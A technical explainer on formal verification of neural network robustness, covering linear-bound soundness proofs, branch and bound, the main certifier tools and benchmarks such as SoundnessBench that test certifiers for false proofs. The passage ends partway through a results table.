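- *If h ≥ 0*, then ReLU(h) = h. The lower bound λh is at most h, because λ is at most 1. For the upper bound, the claim is that h ≤ u(h - l)/(u - l). Multiplying both sides by the positive number u - l gives hu - hl ≤ uh - ul. Subtracting uh from both sides leaves -hl ≤ -ul, and dividing by the positive number -l leaves h ≤ u, which is true by assumption.

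This covers every real number h in the interval and does not depend on the particular network, so the rule is sound for any ReLU neuron, provided l and u are correct. These bounds come from back-substitution, which needs its own proof.

Suppose y is at most some expression containing the term w·n, where n is a neuron with lower bound L and upper bound U. If w is positive or zero, w·n ≤ w·U. If w is negative, w·n ≤ w·L, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. Replacing w·n with the matching bound therefore never lowers the expression, so it remains an upper bound on y. The replacements eventually end because each one leads to earlier neurons.

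In Case 3, DeepPoly stores the interval [λl, u] for the ReLU's output, so with λ = 1 the lower end is l, which is negative. Singh and colleagues warn that raising it to 0 would be incorrect, even though ReLU's output is never negative. Their proofs for later layers assume that the interval contains every value the linear bounds allow, including values the neuron never takes.

All of this is about exact arithmetic on real numbers. The DeepPoly paper adds a separate version of the rules that allows for rounding.

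### The same rule without its constant

Suppose a programmer drops the constant from the upper bound, so that 0.5h + 1 becomes 0.5h. Back-substitution now gives

y ≤ 0.5·h1 + 0.5·h2 = x1 ≤ 1.

The certifier reports y < 1.5 as proven, but the input (1, 1) gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, so y = 2. As the proof above shows, the rule would need h ≤ 0.5h for positive h and 0 ≤ 0.5h for negative h. Both inequalities are false, so the bound holds only when h is zero.

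On this network, comparing the faulty rule's bound with the true outputs for a few dozen random inputs would almost certainly reveal the error, because the true output exceeds 1 on about 31% of the input square. A test that only checks verdicts could easily miss it. For y < 2.5, the faulty certifier returns "proven", which is correct, while the sound one returns "unknown", so the programmer might even think the new version is more precise.

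The error also has no effect on many input regions. The missing constant, -ul/(u - l), appears in the rule only when h can have either sign. If x1 lies in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [-0.25, 0.25], h1 and h2 are always positive, and the faulty certifier correctly computes y ≤ 2. Even when h can have either sign, the constant is small if the interval is narrow. For h between -0.01 and 0.01 it is only 0.005, and other approximations in the analysis can easily hide an error of that size.

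In larger networks, checking a verdict against actual inputs becomes less reliable, because inputs that would disprove it can be very hard to find. Gowal and colleagues searched for a misclassified variant of an image of an eight using projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the network's error. After 200 steps from each of ten random starts, the network still classified the worst image they had found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found a variant within the same limits that the network classified as a two. If a faulty certifier had reported the original image as safe, the attack's failure would have seemed to confirm the verdict.

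A smaller mistake can go undetected in a thorough test on the running example. The constant μ in the zonotope rule is exactly half the constant in DeepPoly's upper bound. If a programmer used μ in DeepPoly's bound by mistake, the bound would become 0.5h + 0.5, which is false at h = 2, where ReLU(h) is 2 and the bound is 1.5. Yet back-substitution would give y ≤ x1 + 1, which holds everywhere on the input square, and the final bound of 2 is the exact maximum, so no input to this network could expose the error. A sign error would be hard to overlook, because it would turn the bound into 0.5h - 1 and lead to y ≤ -1, which contradicts y ≥ 0.

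A correct final bound doesn't show that the rule behind it is correct, so someone has to check the rule itself, either by hand, as above, or with an automatic tool such as ProveSound.

### Choosing the lower slope

The soundness proof holds for any lower slope λ between 0 and 1, so the designer is free to choose. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u - l). CROWN's adaptive version and DeepPoly use 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the two bounds. For l = -1 and u = 3, slope 0 leaves an area of 6 and slope 1 an area of 2, so both methods use 1.

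In the running example l = -2 and u = 2, and the two areas are equal. DeepPoly's rule then picks slope 0 and CROWN's picks slope 1. This doesn't affect the upper bound on y, where both coefficients are positive and the lower lines never enter, but it changes the lower bound considerably:

| Method | Lower bound on ReLU(h) | Resulting range of y |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 | 0 to 4 |
| Zonotope | 0.5h | -1 to 3 |
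| Fast-Lin | 0.5h | -1 to 3 |
| DeepPoly | 0 | 0 to 3 |
| CROWN, adaptive | h | -2 to 3 |
| True range | | 0 to 2 |

All of these ranges are sound. Slopes 0 and 1 leave the same area at each neuron but lead to different bounds on y, so minimising the area is only a rule of thumb. It considers each neuron separately, while the best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses that neuron's output.

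The rule of thumb works well in practice. Zhang and colleagues compared adaptive CROWN with Fast-Lin on two image classifiers, one with four layers of 1,024 neurons and one with seven. They measured how far an image could change before the method failed to guarantee the classification. The adaptive slopes increased this distance by an average of 19% to 26%, but the computation took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. CROWN is probably slower partly because it has to carry two sets of coefficients back through the network, one for the upper bound and one for the lower, whereas Fast-Lin's parallel lines let it use one set for both.

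### How far back to substitute

Back-substitution can stop at any layer and use the stored intervals to bound the neurons that remain in the expression. In the running example, stopping immediately gives y ≤ 2 + 2 = 4. After one step, the expression is 0.5·h1 + 0.5·h2 + 2, and the intervals for h1 and h2 still give 4. The next step introduces x2 twice with opposite signs, so x2 cancels and the bound falls to 3.

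Going all the way back takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues give CROWN's time complexity as O(m²n³) for a network with m layers of n neurons, so doubling the depth multiplies the work by about four and doubling the width by about eight. The depth is squared because every layer needs its own bounds before the certifier can choose the right ReLU case, and computing them means going back through all the earlier layers.

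*Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tests a limit on the number of steps on eight image classifiers with six or nine layers. Further steps helped less and less. In the running example, all of the gain comes from the second step. That example is probably too small to be typical, but it shows that a fixed limit can end the calculation just before the step that matters.

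The order of substitutions also matters when a network has branches. In *ConstraintFlow*, Singh and colleagues report that going back one layer at a time can give tighter bounds than following each path to its end, but that following paths separately allows more parallel computing. The bounds are sound for any order or stopping point, because the proof of back-substitution holds after every replacement.

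### Why a new activation function needs a new rule

Most of the method doesn't depend on the activation function. Zhang and colleagues prove that back-substitution works for any function that lies between two known lines on the interval [l, u]. But someone has to find those lines and prove that the function stays between them. The ReLU proof can't be reused for this because it relies on ReLU being either 0 or h. For example, ReLU's lower bound of 0 is wrong for tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that is negative whenever h is negative.

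DeepPoly's rule for tanh relies on the curve bending upwards below zero and downwards above it. If the input interval [l, u] is entirely above zero, the straight line between the curve's two end points lies below the curve and can serve as the lower bound. Otherwise, the lower bound is a line from the left end point whose slope is the smaller of the curve's slopes at l and u. The curve is at least that steep throughout the interval, so it can't fall below the line. The upper bound mirrors this construction. The proof needs facts about derivatives that aren't needed for ReLU.

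CROWN's rule for the same function is different. When the interval contains zero, the upper bound starts at the left end point and just touches the curve on the positive side, at a point that the program finds by binary search. For h between -2 and 2, rounding to two decimals, the two upper bounds are

- DeepPoly: 0.07h + 0.82
- CROWN: 0.58h + 0.20

At h = 2, DeepPoly's bound of 0.96 is exact, while CROWN's is 1.36. At h = -2, CROWN's bound of -0.96 is exact, while DeepPoly's is 0.68. Neither method is tighter for every h, so a designer again has to choose between sound rules, each with its own proof.

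Operations with several inputs need their own rules. Max pooling outputs the largest of a group of neurons. If one neuron's lower bound is above all the others' upper bounds, that neuron is always the largest, and DeepPoly sets the output equal to it. Otherwise, DeepPoly uses the largest upper bound as a constant upper bound and the neuron with the largest lower bound as the linear lower bound. In LSTMs, a type of recurrent network used for speech, the outputs of activation functions are also multiplied together, so a rule has to bound a curved surface instead of a curve. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) notes that linear bounds for these operations are harder to compute than those for feed-forward networks, and that their precision depends on how tight the input intervals are.

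## The main certifier tools and libraries, and what is fixed in their code

One pass of linear bounds on the running example gave y ≤ 3, which is too weak to prove y < 2.5. Most current certifiers then use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, bounds each one and keeps splitting those that are still undecided.

### Splitting by sign or by input

A certifier can split on the sign of a ReLU's input, because the ReLU is exactly linear once its sign is known. For the running example, the search goes like this:

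| Case | Upper bound on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption | x1 + 2 ≤ 3 | split on h1 |
| h1 ≤ 0 | 0.5·(x1 - x2) + 1 ≤ 2 | close |
| h1 ≥ 0 | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3 | split on h2 |
| h1 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 ≤ 2 | close |
| h1 ≥ 0, h2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 ≤ 2 | close |

The three closed cases cover every input, and each has a bound below 2.5, which proves the property. Splitting on both ReLUs would give the four cases of the hand calculation, with bounds of 2, 2, 2 and 0. The search needs only three because h1 ≤ 0 needs no further split. In a network with thousands of ReLUs, closing a case early avoids checking all the cases that would have branched from it.

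The certifier can also cut the input region into smaller boxes. As a box shrinks, so do the intervals for h1 and h2, and the upper lines move closer to the ReLUs. Halving the range of x1 gives y ≤ 1.33 for the lower half, which proves the property there, and y ≤ 2.67 for the upper half, which is too high. Splitting the upper half again gives upper bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, so three boxes also prove the property. But the number of boxes grows as the limit approaches the true maximum. For y < 2.01, the same halving needs nine boxes, while the three sign cases are enough for any limit above 2.

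Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five. Halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image once would produce 2^3072 boxes. PyRAT's developers therefore split inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

Sigmoid and tanh remain curved even when the sign of their input is fixed. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound* (2024) extends branch-and-bound search to general nonlinear operations, including the multiplications and divisions in LSTMs and transformers, where earlier work had mostly handled a few simple activation functions. The bounds tighten with each split but may never become exact. MathWorks, whose MATLAB software has an interface to α,β-CROWN, therefore describes that tool's core method as complete only for networks whose nonlinearities are all piecewise linear, such as ReLU.

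### Tighter bounds within each case

Developers have put much of their effort into better bounds, because every case that closes early saves work. α-CROWN adjusts the lower slopes λ by gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes them in the direction that improves the final bound. In the running example, the lower bound on y is -2 times the larger of the two slopes. CROWN's starting slopes of 1 give -2, and lowering both to 0 gives the true minimum of 0. The upper bound of 3 doesn't depend on λ, so α-CROWN alone still can't prove y < 2.5.

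A plain bound calculation also forgets the assumption that defines a case. When h1 and h2 are both at least 0, y equals 2·x1, and the smallest value of 2·x1 on the whole input square is -2. *β-CROWN* brings the assumption into the bound. Since h1 and h2 can't be negative here, subtracting non-negative multiples of them can only lower the expression:

y ≥ 2·x1 - β1·h1 - β2·h2, for any β1, β2 ≥ 0.

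With β1 = β2 = 1, everything on the right cancels and the bound becomes y ≥ 0. The program searches for good values of β in the same way as for λ. Every λ from 0 to 1 and every non-negative β gives a valid bound, so a badly tuned optimiser makes the bound less precise but not unsound. However, a program that let β become negative could produce a false proof.

Mixed-integer programming writes the choice of sign into the constraints. For a ReLU with input h between -2 and 2 and output r, the constraints are

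r ≥ 0, r ≥ h, r ≤ 2z and r ≤ h + 2(1 - z), with z equal to 0 or 1.

Setting z = 0 forces r to be 0, and setting z = 1 forces r to equal h. If z could be a fraction, then at h = 1 the value z = 0.75 would allow r = 1.5, the same value that made the linear bounds fail at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Requiring z to be a whole number rules this out and lowers the maximum of y to 2. α,β-CROWN's developers use this formulation for smaller networks and, for certain benchmarks, the commercial solver Gurobi.

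A cutting plane is an extra inequality that every real run of the network satisfies but some points allowed by the loose description violate. In the running example, the cutting plane y ≤ x1 + 1 holds on the whole input square and lowers the bound from 3 to 2 without any splitting. Bounding each ReLU separately can't produce this inequality, because it limits the two ReLUs jointly. α,β-CROWN adds cutting planes to bound propagation through GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. ERAN has a related method, PRIMA, which bounds groups of neurons together.

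NeuralSAT takes clause learning from SMT solvers. When the solver finds that a case contains no counterexample, it identifies the assumed signs responsible and records that combination to avoid examining it again. In the running example, h1 ≤ 0 alone keeps y at or below 2, so the solver can record that any counterexample to y < 2.5 must have h1 > 0. In a larger search, it might reach such a conclusion after fixing fifty other signs. If the conclusion didn't depend on them, it remains valid when they change.

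### Star sets

NNV and nnenum describe sets of values by star sets. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define a star set as all points of the form

x = c + α1·v1 + ... + αm·vm, with Pα ≤ q,

where c is a fixed centre, the v's are fixed directions, and the last part is a list of linear constraints on the coefficients α. A zonotope is the special case in which the constraints only keep each coefficient between -1 and 1.

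In the running example, (h1, h2) = α1·(1, 1) + α2·(1, -1), with both coefficients between -1 and 1. Assuming h1 ≥ 0 only adds the constraint α1 + α2 ≥ 0. An affine layer changes the centre and the directions but not the constraints. *NNV* (2020) gives this ease of calculation as the reason star sets are much faster than general polyhedra for the same exact analysis.

Splitting on both signs produces four stars, and a linear-programming solver finds that the largest values of y on them are 2, 2, 2 and 0. Exact stars also show which inputs violate a false property. If the property is y < 1.5, the violating inputs in the star with both signs positive are those with x1 ≥ 0.75 and x2 between -x1 and x1. Since each undecided ReLU can double the number of stars, both tools first try approximate descriptions that take less computation.

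### The tools side by side

Most of the details below come from the developers' own descriptions in the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues. The ERAN entry follows ETH Zurich's guide to the tool.

| Software | What it computes | What it accepts | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| auto_LiRPA (library) | Intervals and linear bounds, with optimised slopes | PyTorch models as general computation graphs | PyTorch, CUDA |
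| α,β-CROWN | auto_LiRPA's bounds with branch and bound, cuts and integer programming | Most architectures, including transformers | auto_LiRPA; Gurobi for some benchmarks |
| ERAN | Zonotopes and DeepPoly bounds, optionally refined by a solver | Fully connected, convolutional and residual networks; ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, max pooling | ELINA (a library of abstract domains), Gurobi, TensorFlow |
| Marabou | SMT solving with case splits | Networks with linear constraints on inputs and outputs | A linear-programming engine |
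| NeuralSAT | Clause learning combined with bounds | All regular-track benchmarks of 2026 | Gurobi |
| PyRAT | Several kinds of zonotope, with branch and bound | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks | Code under a closed-source licence |
| NNV | Star sets; conformal inference | Feed-forward, recurrent and graph networks; video | MATLAB |
| n2v | Star sets, zonotopes and intervals; conformal inference | All benchmarks of 2026 | PyTorch; HiGHS, an open-source solver |
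| nnenum | Star sets and cheaper abstractions | ReLU networks | GLPK, optionally Gurobi |
| CORA | Zonotopes, splitting both inputs and neurons | Networks alone or as controllers of a physical system | MATLAB, GPU |

Marabou did not compete in 2025 or 2026, but Vehicle's *Verifier Backends* still lists it as the supported certifier, with auto_LiRPA only under consideration. NNV's developers wrote its successor, n2v, in Python instead of MATLAB so that deep-learning researchers could adopt it more easily.

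NNV and n2v have both star-set methods, which aim at proofs, and conformal inference, which gives a statement about most inputs. Conformal inference runs the network on sampled inputs and calculates a region that should contain the output of another randomly drawn input with a chosen probability. Tumlin and colleagues offer it for networks that exact methods can't handle in practice, because its computing time depends on how long the network takes to run, not on its internal structure. In the running example, y exceeds 1.9 on only about 2.6% of the input square, so a region with 97% coverage could end at 1.9 even though y reaches 2. Such a result is evidence that a property holds on every input, but it doesn't prove it.

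SobolBox, a counterexample search from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, can report "unsat" without a proof if its sampling and optimisation find no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound.

### Which parts the soundness arguments cover

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* gives a pen-and-paper proof of the central theorem behind auto_LiRPA. The library represents a model as a graph without loops, where each node is one operation. The algorithm back-substitutes from the output to the inputs. When a value feeds several later nodes, the algorithm adds up the coefficients from all of them before going further back. The theorem shows that the final bounds are valid for any such graph if the rule for each operation is valid. New architectures therefore need no new proof as long as their operations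 have valid rules.

Branch and bound adds another condition, that the cases together cover the whole input region. Splitting a box in half meets this condition, but the program must also keep track of the open boxes. α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of them at once on a GPU, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). If a bug dropped one of these boxes from the queue, the program could return "proven" without examining it, even though the theorem about bounds would still be true.

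ERAN's domains, DeepPoly and DeepZ (its zonotope analysis), have published proofs. ETH Zurich also claims soundness under floating-point arithmetic, but not for the solver that refines the bounds in the RefineZono and RefinePoly modes, so users who choose these modes for more precision lose this assurance. ERAN's option for complete answers also uses mixed-integer programming.

In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, PyRAT's developers say that its bounds are always sound and that it is complete for ReLU networks. They also say that it accounts for rounding, though the 2026 description limits this to CPUs. The closed-source licence makes it harder for outsiders to check how the program implements the method.

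The mathematics of exact star sets is simple because the stars contain exactly the values that the network can produce, but the call to the linear-programming solver is delicate. If GLPK or Gurobi wrongly reports that no point satisfies a star's constraints, nnenum may discard a case that contains a counterexample. NeuralSAT also depends on Gurobi, although NeuralSAT and Marabou can both output proofs for a separate program to check.

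None of these arguments covers the code that reads the network and property files, and the proofs over real numbers don't cover the GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics card. Bugs in the code around the analysis do happen. David Shriver reports that Agate, a new certifier he entered in the 2026 competition, returned invalid counterexamples because of a last-minute bug in the step that prepares them for output.

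Comparing several tools catches some errors, but only if the tools don't share the faulty part. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal certifier from RWTH Aachen University, uses the auto_LiRPA library for its bounds, as α,β-CROWN does, so an unsound rule in that library could make both tools' results wrong. NeuralSAT, α,β-CROWN and nnenum can all call the solver Gurobi, so an error in Gurobi could affect all three.

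Developers also tune their tools. NNV's team chooses a sequence of methods for each benchmark, usually a search for counterexamples followed by increasingly precise star-set analyses. ETH Zurich recommends different ERAN settings for fully connected and convolutional networks. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. If every available method is sound, tuning affects only how many properties the tool proves and how fast. Different settings also run different code, so a good record with one configuration is weak evidence that another is reliable. In NNV, tuning can also replace a proof with a conformal estimate.

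Choosing the right certifier can increase the number of images verified, but the gain varies. ETH Zurich reports that on a large convolutional network for handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.3, DeepPoly verified 43% of the images in an average of 88 seconds, and DeepZ verified 37% in 17 seconds. With changes of up to 0.2, DeepZ verified 79% and DeepPoly 78%, and DeepZ still took far less time.

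### Adding an activation function by hand

The complaint that these platforms offer no systematic way to design a certifier is easiest to judge by looking at what a developer has to write. auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators* describes the work for a new operation, such as an activation function:

1. Write a PyTorch function that computes the operation, with a "symbolic" method that lets auto_LiRPA recognise it when it converts the model through ONNX.
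2. Write a PyTorch module that uses this function.
3. Write a "Bound" class with the operation's bounding rules.
4. Add an entry that links the operation's name to the class, and pass it to the library when loading the model.

Most of the mathematics is in the Bound class. According to auto_LiRPA's *API Usage*, the class has separate methods for running the operation normally, propagating intervals, carrying linear bounds forward and carrying them backward. The backward method receives the coefficients from later layers and returns a constant and coefficients for the operation's inputs. For a ReLU in the running example, the method receives an upper-bound coefficient of 1 and has to return a coefficient of 0.5 and a constant of 1.

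A developer who returned 0 for the constant would recreate the faulty rule that "proves" y < 1.5, and the documented steps don't include a proof or a test that would catch this. A similar mistake is possible with the interval method, which has a default for monotonic operations. The developer can switch it on with one line, but has to know when it applies. The default evaluates only the two ends of the interval, so for a function like h², which falls and then rises, it would turn [-2, 2] into [4, 4] and miss the value 0.

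Still, this is a modest amount of code. To share the new operation, the developer puts the function and the Bound class in the library's operators folder, adds the name to one central list and submits the change. The rule then works for any model that uses the operation, however its layers are arranged.

In ERAN, the code for an activation function is spread more widely. ETH Zurich implements all of ERAN's analyses with ELINA, which includes a separate GPU version of DeepPoly, and a Python program reads the network and starts the analysis. A new activation function therefore probably needs a rule for each domain that should support it, another for the GPU version, and code in the Python program to recognise it. The guide explains how to install and run ERAN but not how to add an activation function. Support can also differ between domains. In ETH Zurich's published results for one network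 with skip connections, DeepZ verified 95% of the images, and the entry for DeepPoly is "N/A".

### Adding an abstract domain

Changing the kind of description is harder. Users of auto_LiRPA can choose among several methods, including intervals, CROWN and combinations of the two, and can define new kinds of input region by writing a "Perturbation" class. One such class covers sentences in which synonyms may replace words. But the methods for linear bounds all use one lower and one upper bound per neuron, and the documented interface has no place for a second lower bound. A designer who wanted to keep both of ReLU's lower bounds, 0 and h, would probably have to change the main algorithm and the backward method of every operation she needed.

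NNV makes star-set domains easier to extend. Its new star sets for video, graphs and uncertain weights all use the definition above, with different centres and directions. Tumlin and colleagues write that a new type of data now requires only a suitable version of this definition and code connecting each layer type to the shared calculations.

ModelStar, the version for uncertain weights, lets a certifier check whether a network still works after its weights are rounded to save memory. In a test on 100 images of handwritten digits, Tumlin and colleagues changed the weights of one layer by up to 0.2% of that layer's weight range, about the rounding error of 8-bit storage. ModelStar verified 69 of the images, and an earlier method verified 13. The code so far covers only fully connected and two-dimensional convolutional layers, and the template wouldn't help with a domain that isn't a star set.

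### Thousands of lines against tens

In *ConstraintFlow*, Singh and colleagues report that their language needs one line to define the description attached to each neuron, while existing frameworks need more than 50. The rules for any of the certifiers they tried take fewer than 45 lines, compared with thousands in existing frameworks. A description with two lower and two upper linear bounds also takes one line, although the designer then has to write rules that supply the additional bounds.

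As with the 13-line DeepPoly, the figures compare a specification with working software. The line counts leave out the language's compiler and runtime, which handle much of the work of loading networks, managing memory and computing quickly. They are also a poor guide to the effort of making a small change to an existing library, since adding an activation function to auto_LiRPA takes only one class and a few short pieces of code around it.

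auto_LiRPA was itself an answer to a similar complaint. Before 2020, researchers who wanted linear bounds for residual, recurrent or graph networks, or for transformers, wrote a new implementation each time. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* compares this with the days when researchers derived gradients by hand for every network. The library now derives the bounds from the model's own code.

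α,β-CROWN can also bound functions that include more than a network. To show that a controller is stable, an engineer may have to prove that a quantity called the Lyapunov function decreases at every step. Li and colleagues combine the controller, the physical system and the Lyapunov function into one graph, and α,β-CROWN then bounds the change in the Lyapunov function. Switching to another control property usually takes a few lines of PyTorch. For this kind of problem, the fixed domain may hardly matter.

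In 2024, ConstraintFlow's soundness checker could not yet handle sigmoid or tanh, which ERAN and auto_LiRPA already supported.

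## Testing certifiers on problems with known answers

The published proofs behind the main certifiers don't cover most of their code, so developers have to test it. A test compares a program's answer with the right one, which is often unknown for hard verification problems. In *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), for example, 133 of the 713 test problems had no known answer, because no certifier in that study or in the competition had solved them. If a new certifier reports one of these as proven, users can't tell from the output whether it has a better method or a bug.

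### Why comparing certifiers isn't enough

If one certifier answers "sat" and another "unsat", it is fairly easy to find out which is wrong. *DelBugV* (2023), which presents a debugging tool for certifiers, describes running the network on the claimed counterexample. If the input breaks the property, the certifier that answered "unsat" is faulty; otherwise, the one that answered "sat" is.

This doesn't help when nobody claims a counterexample. *DeepGalaxy* (2022) treats a certifier as faulty if its answer differs from those of all the others, but several certifiers can share an error, and sometimes only one gives an answer. That happened in the 2023 competition with a set of vision transformers, image classifiers with the architecture behind language models, which the α,β-CROWN team had contributed. No participant found a counterexample to any of the properties, and Marabou reported all of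 them as proven. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

Some benchmark designers deliberately keep problems with known counterexamples to catch unsound tools. Ladner and colleagues report that these make up about 18% of the problems in CIFAR100, an image benchmark. But an ordinary attack can probably find these counterexamples, and many certifiers run such an attack before they compute any bounds. If the attack finds a counterexample, the certifier stops without running the code that produces proofs.

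### Counterexamples planted during training

Zhou and colleagues therefore train networks to have counterexamples that attacks miss. They create each problem as follows:

1. Draw a random input and assign it one of two classes at random. The property is that the network gives this class to every input whose coordinates all lie within ε of the original.
2. Move every coordinate up or down by 98% to 100% of ε. This gives a point near a corner of the allowed box.
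3. Train the network to misclassify that point and to classify the rest of the box correctly.
4. Attack the trained network, and discard the problem if the attack finds any counterexample.

The two training goals conflict because the network must be wrong at one point and right almost everywhere around it. Zhou and colleagues aim for the wrong class to score only 0.01 higher than the right one at that point, because a larger margin makes the counterexample easier to find. In each round of training, an attack searches the box for misclassified inputs, and the network trains on the results of the last 300 rounds instead of just the latest. In tests on one architecture, an average of 5.8 to 10 out of ten counterexamples stayed hidden with the small margin, compared with at most 1.2 without it. None stayed hidden when the network trained on only the latest round's results.

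The final attack is much stronger than those most certifiers can run in practice. It includes projected gradient descent with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps. The counterexamples it misses occupy tiny regions. In the two networks where Zhou and colleagues measured this, the planted counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 away from an input that the network classified correctly, while the boxes extended 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction.

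The resulting benchmark, SoundnessBench, has 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. It also has 260 ordinary problems, so that developers can't assume that every property is false. Zhou and colleagues gave α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou 100 seconds per problem. Most of the networks exposed no errors, but three certifiers reported false proofs:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on two networks with average pooling, which together had ten hidden counterexamples. When splitting on neurons, both tools reported all ten properties as proven. When splitting the inputs, α,β-CROWN reported seven and NeuralSAT four.
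- The 2023 version of Marabou failed on a network with tanh activations and on two vision transformers. It reported 29 of 30 false properties as proven.

The average-pooling errors came from auto_LiRPA, which computes bounds for both tools. An average-pooling layer slides a window over an image and outputs the mean of the values inside it. auto_LiRPA computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. For three values a, b and c and a window of two, this movement gives one output, (a + b)/2. If the window moves by one, there is a second output, (b + c)/2, and b affects both. The library computed unsound bounds for such layers without a warning. Its developers have since corrected the error.

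This false verdict came from one of the libraries that the critics of existing certifiers had in mind. It is consistent with the theorem behind auto_LiRPA, which guarantees valid bounds only if the rule for each operation is valid. The pooling rule was valid for only some pooling layers. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, but its developers suspect the connection to the quadratic-programming part of Gurobi.

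PyRAT produced no false proofs, but it also proved none of the ordinary properties on the average-pooling networks. A tool that proves nothing can't produce a false proof, so the lack of false proofs on those networks is weak evidence that PyRAT is sound.

### SoundnessBench in the competition

The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench for the competition, and Huan Zhang, the team's faculty co-leader, co-authored it. The team therefore designed a test on which its own tool is ranked, although the original benchmark exposed an error in that tool.

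The 2025 version dropped one of the original precautions. According to Kaulen and colleagues, its description stated that all instances were "sat", so a developer could have avoided every error on this benchmark by never answering "unsat". The 2026 description omits this, and the benchmark has gained a residual network (one with skip connections), bringing it to two networks and 60 problems.

The competition awards a tool 10 points for a right verdict and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers have said only that they will explore using known answers as the ground truth in future. Under the 2026 rules, a false "unsat" would apparently still earn points unless another tool produced a valid counterexample.

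Ladner and colleagues count incorrect results over the whole regular track, which includes SoundnessBench. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. The other five tools had none. These totals are a poor measure of unsound proofs because they include missing counterexamples as well as wrong verdicts. Agate's total also includes the invalid counterexamples caused by its last-minute bug.

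### Logical formulas turned into networks

SAT ReLU, a benchmark by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, is built from Boolean formulas. Each formula consists of clauses such as "p or q or not r", whose variables are either true or false, and it is satisfiable if some assignment makes every clause true. Manino generates formulas that he knows to be satisfiable or unsatisfiable and turns each into a network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

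The clause "p or q or not r" shows how this can work. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause is false only if p = 0, q = 0 and r = 1, and one hidden neuron can detect that case:

u = ReLU(r - p - q).

It equals 1 for that assignment and 0 for the other seven. With one such neuron per clause, the first output is

y1 = 1 - (the sum of all the clause neurons),

so y1 ≥ 1 means that no clause is false.

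The certifier, however, lets p, q and r take any value from 0 to 1. Two more hidden neurons per variable make it possible to exclude fractions:

ReLU(p) - ReLU(2p - 1).

This expression rises from 0 at p = 0 to 0.5 at p = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at p = 1. The second output, y2, sums these expressions over all the variables. The property file requires y2 ≤ 0, which holds only if every variable is 0 or 1. A formula with c clauses and v variables therefore needs c + 2v hidden neurons, or seven for the single clause above. Manino's networks are the same size, though his exact weights may differ.

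Without the condition on y2, an unsatisfiable formula could appear to be satisfied. For example, no assignment satisfies all four clauses "p or q", "p or not q", "not p or q" and "not p or not q". But at p = q = 0.5, every clause neuron outputs ReLU(1 - 0.5 - 0.5) = 0, so y1 = 1, as if the formula were satisfied. The condition on y2 excludes this point because y2 = 1 there.

The benchmark has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with 2 to 100 variables, so it can catch false counterexamples as well as false proofs. In the construction above, small rounding errors can't turn an unsatisfiable formula into a satisfiable one, because every assignment makes at least one clause false, which keeps y1 at 0 or below, far from the required 1.

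But all of SAT ReLU's networks are fully connected, with a single hidden layer of ReLUs, so the benchmark could not have exposed the average-pooling error. Its files come from NeuroCodeBench, a collection that researchers also use to test general program verifiers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) found that those verifiers solved, on average, less than 10% of the problems on whole networks, so they are not yet a practical way to check certifiers' answers.

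### Networks with a short proof

Another approach is to design a network so that a person can prove its property in a few lines, even if the network is large and hard for a certifier to analyze. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) presents nine such constructions, called VeriStress-GT.

One construction uses convex functions, which reach their maximum over a box at a corner. The running example's output y is convex because it is a sum of ReLUs with positive weights. Its values at the four corners of the input square are 2, 2, 0 and 0, so its maximum is 2, which proves y < 2.5 without any splitting. Because the number of corners doubles with each added input, Troxell and colleagues limit how many inputs affect the output.

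A different construction pairs up neurons. Let s be a weighted sum of the inputs and γ a positive number, and consider

ReLU(γ + s) and ReLU(γ - s).

The inputs to the two ReLUs add up to 2γ, so at least one is γ or more. A certifier that bounds each ReLU separately may allow both outputs to be zero. Given ten minutes per problem, PyRAT proved all 14 problems built from such pairs, α,β-CROWN proved 13, NeuralSAT six and Marabou two.

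Troxell and colleagues describe all 225 of their test problems as having analytically proven answers, but the evidence is weaker for some. For 31 problems, they used mixed-integer programming to find the distance to the nearest misclassified input and then chose a slightly smaller region, so those answers depend on a solver. Another 22 problems use polynomial activation functions. For these, they ran a numerical search from 50 random starts for the boundary between the classes inside the region, and kept the problem if the search found none. A failed search does not prove that the region contains no counterexample, as the hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench demonstrate.

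All 225 properties are supposed to be true, so the expected answer is always "unsat":

| Certifier | "unsat" | "sat" | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
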